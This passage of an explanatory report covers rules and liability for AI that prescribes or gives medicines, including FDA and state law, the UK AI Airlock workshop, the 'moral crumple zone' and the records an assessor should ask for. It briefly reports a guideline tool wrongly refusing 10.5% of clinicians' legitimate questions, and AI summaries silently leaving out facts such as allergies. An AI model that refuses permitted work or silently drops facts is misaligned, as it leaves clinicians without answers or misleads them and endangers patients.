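The FDA's guidance doesn't specify whether AI may prescribe. Its reasoning suggests that a system that issues prescriptions by itself is a device, because it replaces a professional's judgement. Software that advises patients directly is also a device under the guidance, which gives the example of a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. The FDA can choose not to enforce its rules against a particular kind of device, so it's still unclear how it will treat services like Doctronic. Utah's waiver covers only state rules, so any federal requirements still apply.

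State law is the main barrier to AI prescribing. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that the licensing and prescribing laws Utah relaxed are based on the assumption that only licensed humans prescribe. A December 2025 presidential order directs federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy, but it does not take away states' authority over prescribing.

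Some states have also passed laws on AI in clinical decisions, but none of the three best known requires a person to approve each dose. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, stops health insurers from letting AI alone decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making independent decisions in psychotherapy. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, is the most relevant to medication. It lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment but requires them to review the records the AI creates.

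The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber in states that authorise it, if the FDA has approved or cleared the product. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and does not appear to have passed either chamber.

### The UK's AI Airlock and hallucination

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme that studies real products together with their developers. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports on a February 2025 workshop about hallucination. The findings are not formal MHRA policy. British device law dates from 2002. It requires a product's benefits to outweigh its foreseeable risks but has no provisions specific to generative AI.

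Some participants proposed sorting uses of language models into three zones. In "no-go" areas, where an error could be severe, a model should never act without human oversight. In "caution" zones, such as writing clinical notes, it could work under close supervision. "Safe" zones would include administration, research support and patient engagement. Calling patient engagement safe seems too lenient, because a patient may ask a chatbot how many tablets to take.

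The workshop also covered SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines and drug information and gives no answer if it finds nothing relevant. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o without these sources produced six in 80 (7.5%). By the 3/n rule, SmartGuideline's true rate of major hallucinations could still be as high as 0.9%. Its safeguards also led it to reply wrongly in 35 tests (10.5%) that it lacked the information, a mistake GPT-4o never made. Its developers later worked on reducing these refusals.

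Participants debated whether missing information can be as harmful as false information, particularly when the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing. A clinician can see when a system refuses to answer, but not when it leaves an allergy out of a summary. The group recommended setting acceptable hallucination rates before approval, controlling model versions and monitoring for changes afterwards.

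### Being able to intervene and having to approve

The table compares these rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Must a person be able to intervene? | Must a person approve each dose? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Not expressly | Law, but applies to medical devices only from August 2028 |
| FDA guidance on decision support | The clinician must be able to review the advice and decide | Not expressly, but software that replaces the clinician's judgement loses the exemption | Final since January 2026, not binding |
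| US state prescribing laws | Not the main concern | A licensed person must prescribe, but need not approve each injection | In force, with waivers in Utah |
| Healthy Technology Act | Not the main concern | No | Not passed |
| AI Airlock workshop | Yes, where errors could be severe | No | Advice to the regulator |

A hospital that wants a nurse to approve every insulin injection will usually have to write that rule itself. The rule should use the word "approve", because a policy that requires only "human oversight" could allow a nurse to watch six robots from a desk without approving each injection.

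### Who answers for one wrong dose

Suppose the fasting patient from the earlier example receives all eight units of insulin. The model missed the note about her endoscopy. The screen showed a prompt to confirm that she was about to eat, and the nurse pressed "yes" and then "approve" without checking. The patient has a seizure and suffers brain damage.

The manufacturer may be responsible if it knew from other hospitals that the model missed fasting notes but did not fix the fault or warn anyone. The hospital may be responsible if it never connected the notes to the robot, or if it gave the nurse more approvals than anyone could have read. The doctor who ordered the insulin may have left the breakfast dose in place after booking the endoscopy. The nurse answered a question wrongly and could have found the right answer a few steps away.

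In this version the nurse carries a real share of the responsibility. If the screen had shown only "Insulin, 8 units, within limits", and the nurse had 40 other doses to approve that hour and no access to the notes, most of that share would move to the manufacturer and the hospital, even though the log would contain the same click.

Courts have so far given little guidance on cases like this. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. A patient could sue the professional and the hospital for negligently using a flawed recommendation, much as they could over a misread test. The paper adds that clinicians may one day also face claims for ignoring an AI tool, if using it becomes standard practice.

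Paying damages is only one part of answering for an error. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates four responsibilities: legal liability, clinicians' duty to review the AI's output, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor the system, and the vendor's duty to keep it accurate. It finds that hospitals and researchers often confuse the four and define none of them well. In one study it reviewed, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

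*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital's written policy on who answers for an error. Developers answer for a proven design flaw, inadequate training data or a known error that they failed to correct. The hospital answers for training, correct installation and the logs. Clinicians answer for the final decision, including when they skip the required check or override a correct recommendation. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together.

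Staff benefit from knowing the rules before anything goes wrong, but the policy makes it easier to blame the clinician than the developer. A log can show in seconds that a nurse skipped a check, while proving a design flaw in a language model could take experts months. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, should help patients because it covers software and lets a court presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

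### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern of blame a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the person nearest the failure, takes the blame for it despite having had little power to prevent it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

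One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a misleading indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. Investigators and the press still put much of the blame on the operators.

An approval point in a hospital can easily create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The manufacturer can say that the nurse had the final decision, and the hospital can say that its policy required a careful check. Both statements would be true even if the nurse had eight seconds and a screen without the fasting note, but the approval would not have protected the patient. One of the intensive care nurses in Istanbul expected this and said that nurses could not blame the AI.

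A good reply to Elish's argument is that patients are safer when a named person is responsible. Someone who will have to explain a decision has a reason to check it and to refuse a bad proposal. An injured patient also knows whom to question. If responsibility is spread over a developer, a hospital, a cloud provider and a committee, each may assume that another has done the checking. Part of Jaiswal and colleagues' criticism of Utah's pilot was that it left patients without a named person who was responsible.

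The two arguments are compatible if people are responsible only for what they can control. The nurse can answer for whether the patient was about to eat, because she could see the patient and reject the dose. She should not have to answer for whether the model read last night's notes. For that, the hospital can name a pharmacist or manager who has the authority to suspend the system, and the manufacturer can name someone who must respond to reports of faults. A hospital that can't give its nurses enough time to check doses should not record their clicks as approvals.

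### How people assign blame when AI is involved

Experiments with hypothetical cases suggest that clinicians may be legally safer if they follow the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for an unusual dose gave the doctor no similar protection.

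*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment and extended it to German doctors and laypeople. It used the same patient and varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor accepted its advice. It also found that following the AI's advice can reduce liability.

Missed diagnoses show a related effect. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it.

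These were short written cases, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. But if real juries react similarly, a nurse who rejects a correct proposal risks more blame than a nurse who approves a wrong one. This would give staff a legal reason to approve, in addition to automation bias. A hospital can reduce this pressure by promising in writing not to discipline anyone who rejects a proposal in good faith, and by recording the reason for each rejection at the time.

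### Records an assessor should ask for

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart does not prove that oversight exists. It recommends evidence such as the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where cases go next and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For a system that prescribes, prepares or gives medicines, an assessor should ask for:

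- The product's legal status in each country where the hospital uses it. In the US, this means the FDA's clearance or approval, or the developer's written reasons for claiming an exemption. In the EU, it includes the date on which the first unit of that model went on sale and every design change since.
- A list of the system's actions, showing which ones need approval and which ones a person only watches.
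- The names of the people on duty as reviewers, with their training and their authority to reject a proposal or suspend the system.
- Rotas and review times, which show whether those people had time to check. An assessor can compare them with the number of approvals in the same shift.
- Results of tests with planted errors, including the failures and what the hospital did about them.
- The agreed limits for hallucinations and omissions, with the results for the version now in use.
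- Reports of incidents and near misses, the manufacturer's replies, and any decision to suspend the system or keep it running.
- The contract with the manufacturer, especially any clause that makes the hospital or its staff pay for the model's errors.
- The policy for keeping logs. The EU's minimum of six months is too short for this purpose, because patients often have years in which to bring a claim.

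The assessor should then pick one wrong proposal from the past year and ask the hospital to reconstruct it, from the data the model received to what the reviewer saw and did. If the hospital can produce only the reviewer's name and the time of the click, it could blame the reviewer without being able to find out what went wrong.
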